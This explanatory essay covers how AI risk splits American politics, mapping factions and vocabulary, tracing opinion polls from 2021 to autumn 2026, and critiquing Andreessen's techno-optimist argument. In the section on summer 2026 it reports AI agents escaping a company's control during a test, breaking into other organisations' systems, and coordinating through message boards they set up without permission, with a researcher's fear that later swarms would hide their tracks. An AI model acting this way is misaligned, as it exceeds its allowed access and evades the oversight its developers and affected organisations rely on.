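# Fear of AI, optimism about AI, and the American left and right, with the case AI ethics researchers make against AGI timelines

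## The camps and the words they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of American party politics in the years after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Much of the argument is about familiar issues such as jobs, electricity bills, privacy and the protection of children. Part of it is about a claim with few precedents in politics, that AI companies may soon build systems more capable than people and lose control of them. Some people on both the left and the right believe this claim, and others on both sides dismiss it. In September 2026, The New York Times mapped the people driving the dispute in *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* and reported that its divisions "do not follow familiar lines". Technology executives who wanted to slow AI development were at odds with President Donald Trump, while populists of both parties,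 who agree on little else, wanted the government to rein in AI.

### Vocabulary

In this debate, *catastrophic risk* means the possibility that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. *Existential risk* is the possibility of human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The Black Death, which may have killed a third of Europe's population, was catastrophic but not existential, because Europe recovered.

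A person's *p(doom)* is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term began as shorthand among rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning and the future of AI, and spread more widely in 2023. The figure is less exact than it looks because people who state one do not all have the same outcome in mind. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has long put the odds of AI "going bad" at roughly 10 to 20 percent, according to The New York Times, but "going bad" could include many outcomes less severe than extinction.

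*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system that matches people across most intellectual work. The term has no agreed definition, so two forecasters who name the same year may be predicting different things. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, or of when *transformative AI* will, which is many writers' term for AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Someone with a short timeline expects one or the other within a few years.

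*Techno-optimists* hold that faster technological development is the main source of human welfare and that restraint does more harm than good. The investor Marc Andreessen promoted the label in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023. An *accelerationist* is a techno-optimist who wants AI development sped up and opposes most regulation of it. Followers call the movement "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, and expect unrestricted progress to solve poverty, war and climate change. They call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists, or "doomers".

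A *doomer*, in the AI debate, is someone who thinks AI catastrophe is likely enough to justify slowing or stopping development. The word was first used for an online subculture of people without hope about overpopulation, peak oil or nuclear weapons. It is mostly an insult, and it is applied to very different people. *Doomers and boosters*, a guide to the dispute in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, as a doomer. It also lists Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who warns of catastrophe while building some of the most advanced systems in the world, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning.

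On the American right, the word "doomerism" often comes with a charge of religious delusion. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments, told Fox News that the belief in an AI apocalypse was "a doomsday cult" with no basis in technical reality. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) repeated his argument approvingly. Sankar was criticising effective altruism, which he regards as the dominant culture of the AI laboratories. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Left-wing writers use a similar word, "doomsaying", against the same companies. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complained that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption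 draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

A few people accept the label "doomer". In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) described how he went from optimism to alarm, starting with economics. He had assumed that automation would keep creating new work, as it had since 1790. Then he asked what would happen if machines could do everything better and more cheaply, and why a state should keep paying an income to people with no economic or political power. Someone can have that fear without expecting extinction. A reader who sees the word "doomer" can therefore infer that the speaker thinks someone is too afraid of AI, but not what that person fears.

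### "Ethics" and "safety"

Two research communities study what can go wrong with AI, and outsiders often confuse them. *AI ethics researchers* concentrate on discrimination, surveillance, labour and corporate power in systems already in use. Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, described a typical case in which a program that learns from biased records refuses a woman the credit limit it would grant a man with identical qualifications. *AI safety researchers* concentrate on keeping advanced systems under control. They worry most about what they call the alignment problem, which is that training and oversight methods that work on today's systems may fail on more powerful ones. Some people belong to both communities, but the two compete for limited funding and for the attention of the public and legislators, which accounts for some of the tension between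 them.

The word "safety" does not reliably identify the second group. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a 2023 guide, says "AI safety" used to refer to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Kate Gage, the executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, keeps a running guide to AI politics that includes a short dictionary of words whose meanings differ between camps. In *The AI Factions*, she gives four senses of "safety". AI safety researchers mean protection from extinction, AI ethics researchers mean freedom from bias and discrimination, and conservatives in Trump's movement mean the protection of children. Investors on the right see the word as a cover for regulatory capture, in which established firms bend the rules to keep rivals out. A senator who promises "AI safety" may therefore mean a ban on chatbots for twelve-year-olds, while a laboratory may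 mean a test for whether a model deceives its operators.

"Accountability" is just as ambiguous. To the safety community it suggests testing a model before release, and to left-wing critics of the companies, antitrust cases and subpoenas. "Democratize AI" can mean public ownership or, as Andreessen's firm uses it, free release of the software with little regulation. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023) proposed using such differences to identify a speaker's camp, since one camp describes the dangers of AI in terms of safety, another in terms of ethics, and others in terms of national security or economics. This works as a rough guide, but less well than in 2023, because nearly every politician who speaks about AI now claims to favour safety.

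### Three questions and six factions

People in this debate disagree on at least three questions, and answering one does not settle the others: how capable AI will become and how soon, how dangerous it is, and whom to trust with it.

Andreessen and Amodei both expect enormous things from AI but disagree about the danger. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, but LeCun has for years dismissed the other two's warnings as overblown. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the premise that boosters and doomers share. According to the summary of their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in Thompson (2026), *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they regard AI as important in the way that electricity, the car and the internet were.

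Trust divides people who otherwise agree. Sankar calls belief in the AI apocalypse a cult. Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known AI ethics researchers, also likens the AI industry to a collection of cults, with preachers of the end times and followers who believe them, according to the Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026) in *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること*. Sankar concludes that Americans should put AI to work for national prosperity, while Gebru concludes that the companies are escaping responsibility for what they build. The AI Now Institute, a research group close to her position, also puts power first. Its *Artificial Power* argues that the question to ask about OpenAI is whether its unaccountable power is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful.

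A single line from left to right can show at most one of these disagreements. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, instead sorts the participants into six groups. The table uses her names for them. The answers combine her descriptions with statements by members of each faction and with other accounts, chiefly The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* for the right-wing populists.

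| Faction | How capable, and how soon? | How dangerous? | Whom to trust? | Usual party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech right | Capable enough to bring abundance; some members mock the idea of a "machine god" | The greater danger is regulation that protects established firms and helps China | Private companies, under one federal law that overrides state laws | Republican, though its political committees support candidates of both parties |
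| AI safety | Possibly beyond human control, and soon enough to need rules now | Catastrophe is possible, extinction included | Laboratories only under binding rules; members disagree about Anthropic | Neither; it courts both |
| AI ethics | Doubts that AGI is near | The harm is already here: bias, discrimination, surveillance | Outside scrutiny of the large companies, whose own word is not enough | Broadly left; no campaign spending |
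| AI populists | No common forecast | Job loss, surveillance, deepfakes, climate costs, concentrated wealth | The public, against a "tech oligarchy" | Democratic |
| MAGA populists | No common forecast, but development is too fast | Lost jobs; damage to children, families and local communities | Neither large technology companies nor an unaccountable elite | Republican |
| Pragmatists | No single view | Serious enough for guardrails, not for a halt | Negotiated rules | No fixed party |

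The last row, on the pragmatists, is the least certain. Gage mainly says that they shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns. The rest of the row is based on the closest group in The New York Times' map, a middle group that wants guardrails that would neither halt AI nor let it proceed unchecked.

Other maps partly agree with this one. The Standard has three camps: doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle, which includes the big companies that try not to end up on the wrong side of a political fight. The doomers correspond to Gage's AI safety faction and the accelerationists to her tech right. This scheme has no separate place for people who distrust the companies without expecting an apocalypse, so it leaves out the AI ethics researchers and both sets of populists. *AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used an AI model to summarise the views of about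 740 prominent Twitter accounts from some 400,000 posts, then grouped the summaries into five clusters. Two of them divide Gage's safety faction into people who think good institutions can make AGI safe and people with a high p(doom). A third consists of sceptics about the current approach to AI, and the other two of people who want to push capabilities forward or release models openly. Populists are missing here too, probably because the sample consists of people who talk about AI for a living, whereas the populist factions appear in maps that cover voters and legislators.

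Each faction is also divided internally. In the safety camp, Yudkowsky and his allies want to shut development down, while others work with or for Anthropic. Gage writes that some in the camp see the company as a hypocrite and others see it as the best hope. Among conservatives, the tech right and Trump's populist base are openly fighting over *preemption*, a federal rule that cancels or blocks state laws on the same subject. The trade unions have no single position, since construction workers want the jobs that data centres bring. Not all AI populists think a moratorium on data centres is the right fight to pick.

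Some alliances cross party lines. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was planning to work with libertarian Republicans on surveillance, an old common cause that AI had strengthened. Axios also described Humans First, a group that says it represents Trump's base on AI. People familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House. According to Gage, the safety, ethics and AI populist camps have no power there either, while the tech right has money and access.

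### From 2018 to the summer of 2026

The camps took shape over several years. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men, and their study became a model for AI ethics research. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* recounts that by 2019 leading effective altruists considered rogue AI the most pressing existential threat of the next century, and that the foundation Open Philanthropy, once very sceptical of the idea, was becoming the movement's most influential funder. In 2021 Gebru and others published the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models, programs that learn to predict text. ChatGPT followed in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems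 for at least six months. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, AI ethics researchers objected that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did sign a second statement, in May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with that of nuclear war. In 2025 the dispute spread to Trump's coalition. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* set Musk, Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel on one side and nationalist populists such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, on the other. Late that year Bannon joined Hinton and Bengio in signing a statement against building "superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) without confidence that it would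 be safe. NonZero Newsletter singled out his signature as the new development. In December Trump took the industry's side with an executive order. According to Sanders and Schneier's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), the order directed his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them.

Events between July and September 2026 changed the argument. In late July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are programs in which a language model carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A fuller report in August, by independent researchers whom OpenAI had brought in, described about 1,200 agents coordinating through message boards they had set up without permission. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out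 for AI Risk Deniers* counted five further intrusions by companies' own agents, four disclosed by Anthropic and one by Meta. yomoyomo adds a case at Google that the company had kept quiet about, and one in which OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government health-insurance site and the notification came 84 days later. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* dates to 8 September a warning by the researcher Jacob Coxon that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and was resigning from Anthropic, was the latest of several people to leave leading companies and speak openly about the risks. Days later Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown of AI development. Altman, who in 2025 had called the coming changes gradual and manageable, agreed with him. Musk wrote, "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis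 of Google DeepMind supported the essay but said the details still needed work. Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown.

The factions read these events differently. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind the August report, wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and feared that later swarms of agents would hide their tracks better. In mid-September, Sankar denied that the country was on a runaway train. Gebru rejected talk of models going rogue and compared it to discussing whether a collapsed bridge had decided to fall. After a collapse, she said, people ask who built such a flimsy bridge, and whether the builders had permits and passed inspections.

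## What opinion polls show about Republicans and Democrats

In 2023, Republicans were at least as likely as Democrats to see AI as a threat to humanity, and clearly more likely on some questions. By the autumn of 2026, Democrats were the more worried party on most questions, although many Republicans were worried too. The parties differ by more than 20 points on whether AI is developing too fast, but they do not differ on whether AI will almost certainly destroy humanity.

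### The trend since 2021

Ipsos surveyed 4,415 adults for Reuters in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* (2023) reported that 61 percent agreed that AI threatens humanity's future. Among people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020, 70 percent agreed, compared with 60 percent of Joe Biden's voters. In a YouGov poll that year for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, 78 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Three points is too little to distinguish from chance in a poll of ordinary size, so only the Ipsos poll clearly showed more concern on the right.

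The Pew Research Center has the longest series of AI polls with constant wording. Since 2021 it has asked people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) put the share who were more concerned than excited at 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since.

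The national figure held steady after 2023, but the figures for each party changed. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in both 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats, in a Pew Research Center (2025) survey of 5,023 adults. Mahoning Matters, a local news site in Ohio, gives the Democratic figure for 2023 as 46 percent, which implies a Republican figure of roughly 61 percent. The gap therefore closed mainly because Republican concern fell by about ten points, while Democratic concern rose by five. Even so, only 11 percent of Republicans were more excited than concerned in 2025.

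A second series of polls, which Rutgers University researchers have continued into 2026, shows Republicans overtaking Democrats in confidence in AI to act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had that confidence. By the summer of 2026 the figures were 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Overall confidence was 46 percent both times. The researchers recruit respondents through an online market research company rather than by random sampling, so the exact levels are less reliable than Pew's. But both polls used the same company's panel and similar samples of around 5,000 people, and the parties' combined shift of 23 points is hard to attribute to sampling alone.

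Fear of AI changed sides between 2023 and 2026, but Democrats were more in favour of regulating it throughout. In May 2023, when Trump's voters were more fearful of AI than Biden's, 82 percent of Biden's voters and 70 percent of Trump's wanted the federal government to regulate it, according to a Fox News poll described in Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*. In a survey of local officials in 2022, repeated in 2023, Democrats supported regulation more strongly and consistently than Republicans, though Republican support rose to a majority between the two waves. In the Rutgers survey of 2026, 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

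### Four polls in the autumn of 2026

The four most informative recent polls all followed the summer's disclosures about runaway AI agents and the September warnings from company leaders.

Public First, a research firm in London, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. As paraphrased in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent believed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate risk. Politico combined the three groups and reported that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted by Common Dreams. The combined figure was 72 percent among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 61 percent among those who voted for Trump.

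Politico grouped people by their 2024 vote rather than by party. This leaves out everyone who did not vote, places independents with the candidate they chose, and counts Democrats who voted for Trump as Trump voters. People outside the two groups were more often unsure about pausing AI development, since 22 percent of the whole sample did not know, compared with 16 percent of Trump's voters and 13 percent of Harris's. Overall, 48 percent wanted a pause and 31 percent wanted development to continue. Harris's voters favoured a pause by 58 to 28 percent, while Trump's were close to evenly split, at 44 to 40.

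From 24 to 28 September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from a randomly sampled panel. In the AP's report, which Boston 25 News carried, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent said "about right" and 8 percent said "too slow". *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans answered "too fast". The parties were much closer on what the government should do. About 8 in 10 adults, including most people in each party, thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

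In the same week, Quinnipiac University asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reported that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, a total of 73 percent. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the sample as 1,202 adults and the margin of error as 3.5 points. The 73 percent figure covers all adults, so it doesn't show how Republicans and Democrats differ.

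ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, also from a randomly recruited panel. When asked to rate possible consequences of the growth of AI, 33 percent saw a "high risk" of human extinction. The figure was 40 percent among Democrats, 34 percent among independents and 24 percent among Republicans, according to ABC's account, republished by The Pulse of NH as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 16 points. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 7 points, even if this was one of the questions ABC put to only half the sample, which would leave perhaps 400 people in each party.

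| Date | Pollster | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | AI threatens humanity's future | 60% (Biden voters) | 70% (Trump voters) |
| 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | AI could eventually threaten the human race | 75% | 78% |
| June 2025 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| September 2026 | Public First for Politico | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% (Harris voters) | 61% (Trump voters) |
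| September 2026 | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| October 2026 | ABC/Post/Ipsos | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% |
| October 2026 | ABC/Post/Ipsos | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |

Each row in the table uses a different question, so the table cannot measure the change exactly. The Reuters/Ipsos and Politico polls are the closest match, since both asked about danger to humanity as a whole and grouped people by presidential vote. A Republican lead of 10 points in the first became a Democratic lead of 11 in the second.

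Some surveys from 2026 show almost no gap between the parties. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) researchers found that 84 percent of Republicans, 85 percent of Democrats and 87 percent of independents perceived a risk to society from AI. Nearly everyone gave the same answer, so the question left little room for the parties to differ. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a more balanced question, about whether AI's effect on the United States over ten years would be positive, negative or equal. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July, 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected a negative effect. Given the size of the party groups and the weighting, that gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it could be zero. Annenberg finished its interviews on 19 July, just before the disclosures about OpenAI's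 agents, and the parties may have moved apart afterwards. Alternatively, its broad question may divide them less than questions about speed or extinction do. Two repeated questions give only a little evidence about whether the gap widened. Quinnipiac University found that the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little between March and September, but that figure covers all adults and could hide opposite movements in the two parties. In a mid-September AP poll quoted by Common Dreams, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, compared with about 4 in 10 Republicans. That comparison spans a year and concerns the environment, so it cannot show whether the summer's events widened the gap on danger to humanity.

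### Why the same public gives 33, 63 and 73 percent

In three polls within a month, the share of Americans who seemed to fear extinction was 63 percent (Politico), 73 percent (Quinnipiac) and 33 percent (ABC). Most of the difference comes from how each pollster separated the worried from the rest, not from a change in opinion.

ABC's 33 percent includes only people who chose "high risk". Politico's 63 percent also includes people who saw a moderate risk. Without them, the total is 37 percent, made up of the 17 percent who thought destruction almost certain and the 20 percent who saw a significant risk. Quinnipiac's 73 percent includes people who were only somewhat concerned, while 38 percent were very concerned. Together, the polls suggest that a little over a third of American adults took the danger very seriously in the autumn of 2026, and that a similar share thought it possible but were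 not greatly alarmed.

The other differences in wording matter too. Quinnipiac asked about concern, whereas ABC and Politico asked about the size of a risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could reasonably be very concerned without calling the risk high. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially" also made it easier to express concern, because respondents only had to worry about a possibility. ABC's respondents could compare extinction with other dangers, including hacking, which 73 percent considered a high risk, and the loss of many jobs, which 65 percent did. Extinction may have looked remote by comparison.

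The size of the party gap also depends on which answers count as fear. Among both Trump's and Harris's voters, 17 percent told Politico's pollsters that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding the 26 percent of Harris's voters and 17 percent of Trump's who saw a significant risk brings the totals to 43 and 34 percent, a gap of 9 points. Including the moderate answers widens the gap to 11. ABC found a larger gap of 16 points, possibly because its poll was taken later, worded the question differently, or sorted people by party instead of by vote.

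Answers to questions about slowing AI down also depend on the options offered. When Politico's pollsters offered a choice between pausing and continuing, 48 percent chose the pause. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Many people evidently want development to slow but not stop, and they can't choose that answer in a poll that offers only pausing or continuing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same preference for slowing over stopping in mid-September.

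### The subjects that divide the parties

Democrats and Republicans differ more over AI's effect on economic inequality than over extinction. ABC found that 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality. In Annenberg's surveys, 58 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, and 66 and 50 percent expected it to harm jobs. The gaps were smaller on privacy (74 and 65 percent) and children's safety online (66 and 57 percent). In each party, 57 percent expected AI to benefit medical research.

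Inequality and the environment divided American parties long before AI, so they predictably divide opinion about AI too. The split over AI's effect on inequality may be recent, however. In December 2025, more than 4 in 10 people in each party expected AI to widen the income gap, which Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* called rare bipartisan agreement. Ten months later, the parties were 30 points apart in ABC's figures. Fox asked which way inequality would move and ABC asked how great the risk was, but that difference seems unlikely to account for all 30 points.

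Data centres divide the parties less than inequality does, and majorities in both parties dislike them. In ABC's October poll, 81 percent of Democrats, 76 percent of independents and 58 percent of Republicans opposed a new data centre in their own community. For people who live near a proposed site, the dispute is about electricity, water and noise, and they do not need an opinion about superintelligence to take a side.

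### Explanations for the reversal

The most obvious explanation is Trump. He returned to office in January 2025 and took the industry's side, and many Republicans may have followed him. The timing fits, since the party gap in Pew's polling had closed by June 2025, and of the two Rutgers surveys that show the parties switching positions, one came before he took office and one after.

If loyalty to Trump were the main cause, his firmest supporters should like AI much more than other Republicans do. ABC's poll separates Republicans who identify with his Make America Great Again movement (MAGA), about 6 in 10 of the party, from the rest. Eighty percent of the MAGA group approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49 percent of other Republicans, but that question measures approval of Trump as much as opinion of AI. A Fox News poll of April 2026 asked about AI itself. Balara (2026), in *Voters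 see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reported that 53 percent of all Republicans and 57 percent of MAGA Republicans had a favourable view of AI, while 61 percent of Democrats had an unfavourable one. If the MAGA group made up 6 in 10 Republicans in that sample too, about 47 percent of the others had a favourable view. The gap between the two Republican groups would then be about 10 points, compared with 31 points on Trump's handling of AI.

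Republicans have also not followed Trump on policies that affect them directly. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026, and the share of Republicans who opposed a data centre in their area rose from 39 percent in February and March to 54 percent in June and July, although Trump supports building them. In October, 54 percent of Republicans told ABC's pollsters that the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Trump's example may have made Republicans more comfortable with AI in general, but it has not persuaded most of them to support light regulation.

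Even the 10-point difference does not prove that Trump changed anyone's mind, because Republicans who already liked AI may have been more drawn to his movement. To separate the two possibilities, researchers would have to tell a random half of a group of Republicans what Trump thinks about AI and then ask the whole group the same questions.

Trust in the government is a second explanation. People may fear a new technology less when they trust those who regulate it, and partisans tend to trust a government led by their own side. In the Fox poll of May 2023, when Biden was president, 59 percent of Republicans were not confident that the government could regulate AI. In March 2025, under Trump, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively, according to Tech Brew. But 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so, which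 suggests they did not distrust regulators in general.

This explanation is hard to tell apart from the first, because both would produce the same result whenever the presidency changes parties. Biden was president in 2021 and 2023, when Republicans were more concerned, and Trump was president in 2025, when they no longer were. The evidence for trust also has a weakness, because although Republicans had more faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI after Trump's return, a majority still thought it was doing too little. Trust in party leaders was also limited. According to the AP, only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

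Age can explain at most part of the party gap, even though young adults are more negative about AI and more likely to vote Democratic. In the AP-NORC poll, according to Pointer's figures, 70 percent of people under 30 and 60 percent of people aged 60 or over answered "too fast." If party made no difference in itself, and every Democrat was under 30 and every Republican was 60 or over, the parties would differ by 10 points. They actually differed by 22, and they are far less divided by age than that. Similarly, in ABC's figures, 65 percent of people under 30 and 53 percent of people aged 40 or over called AI bad for society, a difference of 12 points, while the parties were 16 points apart.

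On Annenberg's question about AI's effect on the country, however, the youngest and oldest groups were 17 points apart and the parties only 5, so age could account for the whole party gap. Age may also help explain why Democrats became more worried. In the Fox poll of December 2025, worry about AI had risen 13 points in two years among voters under 30 and 7 points among all voters. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent in a year, with the sharpest change among young adults. But rising worry among the young cannot explain why Republicans became calmer, and the Republican shift accounts for most of the change in Pew's figures up to 2025.

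Sex explains even less of the party gap. Women were more likely than men to favour a slower pace in the Fox poll. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June, women made up 64 percent of the Democrats and 47 percent of the Republicans. If women were as much as 20 points more worried than men, this 17-point difference in the parties' makeup would by itself account for about 3 points of the party gap (0.17 × 20).

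People's views of AI vary greatly with how familiar they are with it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. But 20 percent of Democrats and 19 percent of Republicans were non-users, so familiarity can be set aside when comparing the parties.

The change of party in the White House therefore fits the reversal better than age, sex or familiarity does, whether it works through Trump's example or through trust in his government. The parties' membership may also have changed. Pew, Reuters and the others report the opinions of whoever identifies with a party at the time. Some people who feared AI in 2023 may since have stopped calling themselves Republicans, and some who liked it may have started. Only a survey that followed the same people from 2023 to 2026 could show how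 many changed their minds.

### Belief and priority

Voters who think AI may end humanity do not necessarily prioritize it when choosing a candidate. The Argument, an online magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25 percent thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

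Subtracting the last figure from the first leaves about 2 percent of voters who both expected AI to kill everyone and named it as a top issue. So about 7 percent of the voters who expected extinction named AI, compared with 6 percent of all voters. Allowing for rounding, those who expected extinction were scarcely more likely than voters overall to consider AI a top issue.

Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks this is because the danger remains theoretical until people see it in their own lives. He compares it with abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular before 2022, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. If the comparison holds, opinion would change rapidly after a visible disaster. His poll predates the disclosures about OpenAI's agents. Another possible explanation is that many respondents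 do not hold the belief very firmly. A person who says on a questionnaire that extinction is likely may never have considered the matter before, or may be expressing a general dislike of AI.

Annenberg's repeated interviews give some support to this second reading. The researchers asked the same people about AI's effect on the country twice, four months apart. The correlation between their answers was 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Most people's views were broadly stable, but many moved at least one step along the answer scale. On data centres the correlation was 0.55, partly because opposition rose so much between the interviews.

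People who fear for humanity do not necessarily fear a machine that escapes control. When Quinnipiac asked adults which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Quinnipiac's 73 percent could therefore be cited both by a politician who promises to punish misuse and by one who promises to halt superintelligence.

The AP-NORC finding that 8 in 10 consider human control of AI highly important is consistent with the 6 percent in Jain's poll. The AP's respondents rated several aims of AI policy and could call any number of them important. The Argument's respondents could make only two choices, so they had to weigh AI against every other problem in the country.

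## What Republican leaders have said and done

Republican politicians disagree about AI as much as their voters do. The American Conservative sorts the right into three camps. Techno-optimists want to build the technology as fast as possible, while sceptics from the religious and populist parts of the party want to restrain it. Most elected Republicans are in the third camp, which favours business and dislikes regulation, and many of them know little about AI. They usually side with the techno-optimists but make minor concessions to voters' worries, such as asking data centres to pay more for electricity. The techno-optimists are the smallest camp, but the Trump administration has mostly done what they wanted.

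### The techno-optimist argument

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, set out the beliefs behind the tech right's position. Most of the text is a list of assertions that begin "We believe", but the main ones form an argument:

1. Everything good depends on economic growth. A society that stops growing falls into internal conflict and then declines.
2. Growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Developed countries are losing population and resources are limited, so only technology can sustain growth forever.
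3. Free markets develop technology best, because the knowledge needed to plan an economy is scattered among buyers and sellers. Society also receives most of the benefit. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of the value it produces.
4. Technology and markets reinforce each other. New products lower prices, and people spend what they save on further products. Andreessen wants to speed this process up deliberately.
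5. The process runs on intelligence and energy. AI adds to the supply of intelligence, which makes it a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire.
6. Slowing AI therefore condemns people it would have saved. Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls such deaths "a form of murder".

The last step does not follow from the one before it. Even if AI could save many lives, slowing it down might save more by preventing deaths that AI would cause. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. Suppose AI could prevent all these deaths and a pause delayed this by a year. With 8 billion people alive, the pause would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the probability of human extinction by 0.015 percentage points (1.2 million divided by 8 billion). Anyone who takes extinction seriously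 would probably accept that trade.

An accelerationist can answer that a pause would not lower the probability, because a rival country would carry on, or that there is no danger. Andreessen relies on the second answer in his manifesto, where he declares that people are and always will be the masters of technology. He gives no reason specific to AI.

His claim about jobs has a similar gap. He argues from comparative advantage that a free market guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Under this principle, even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, because time spent on one task is lost to another. The principle implies that people would still have something to sell, but they might not earn a living from it if machines did nearly everything more cheaply.

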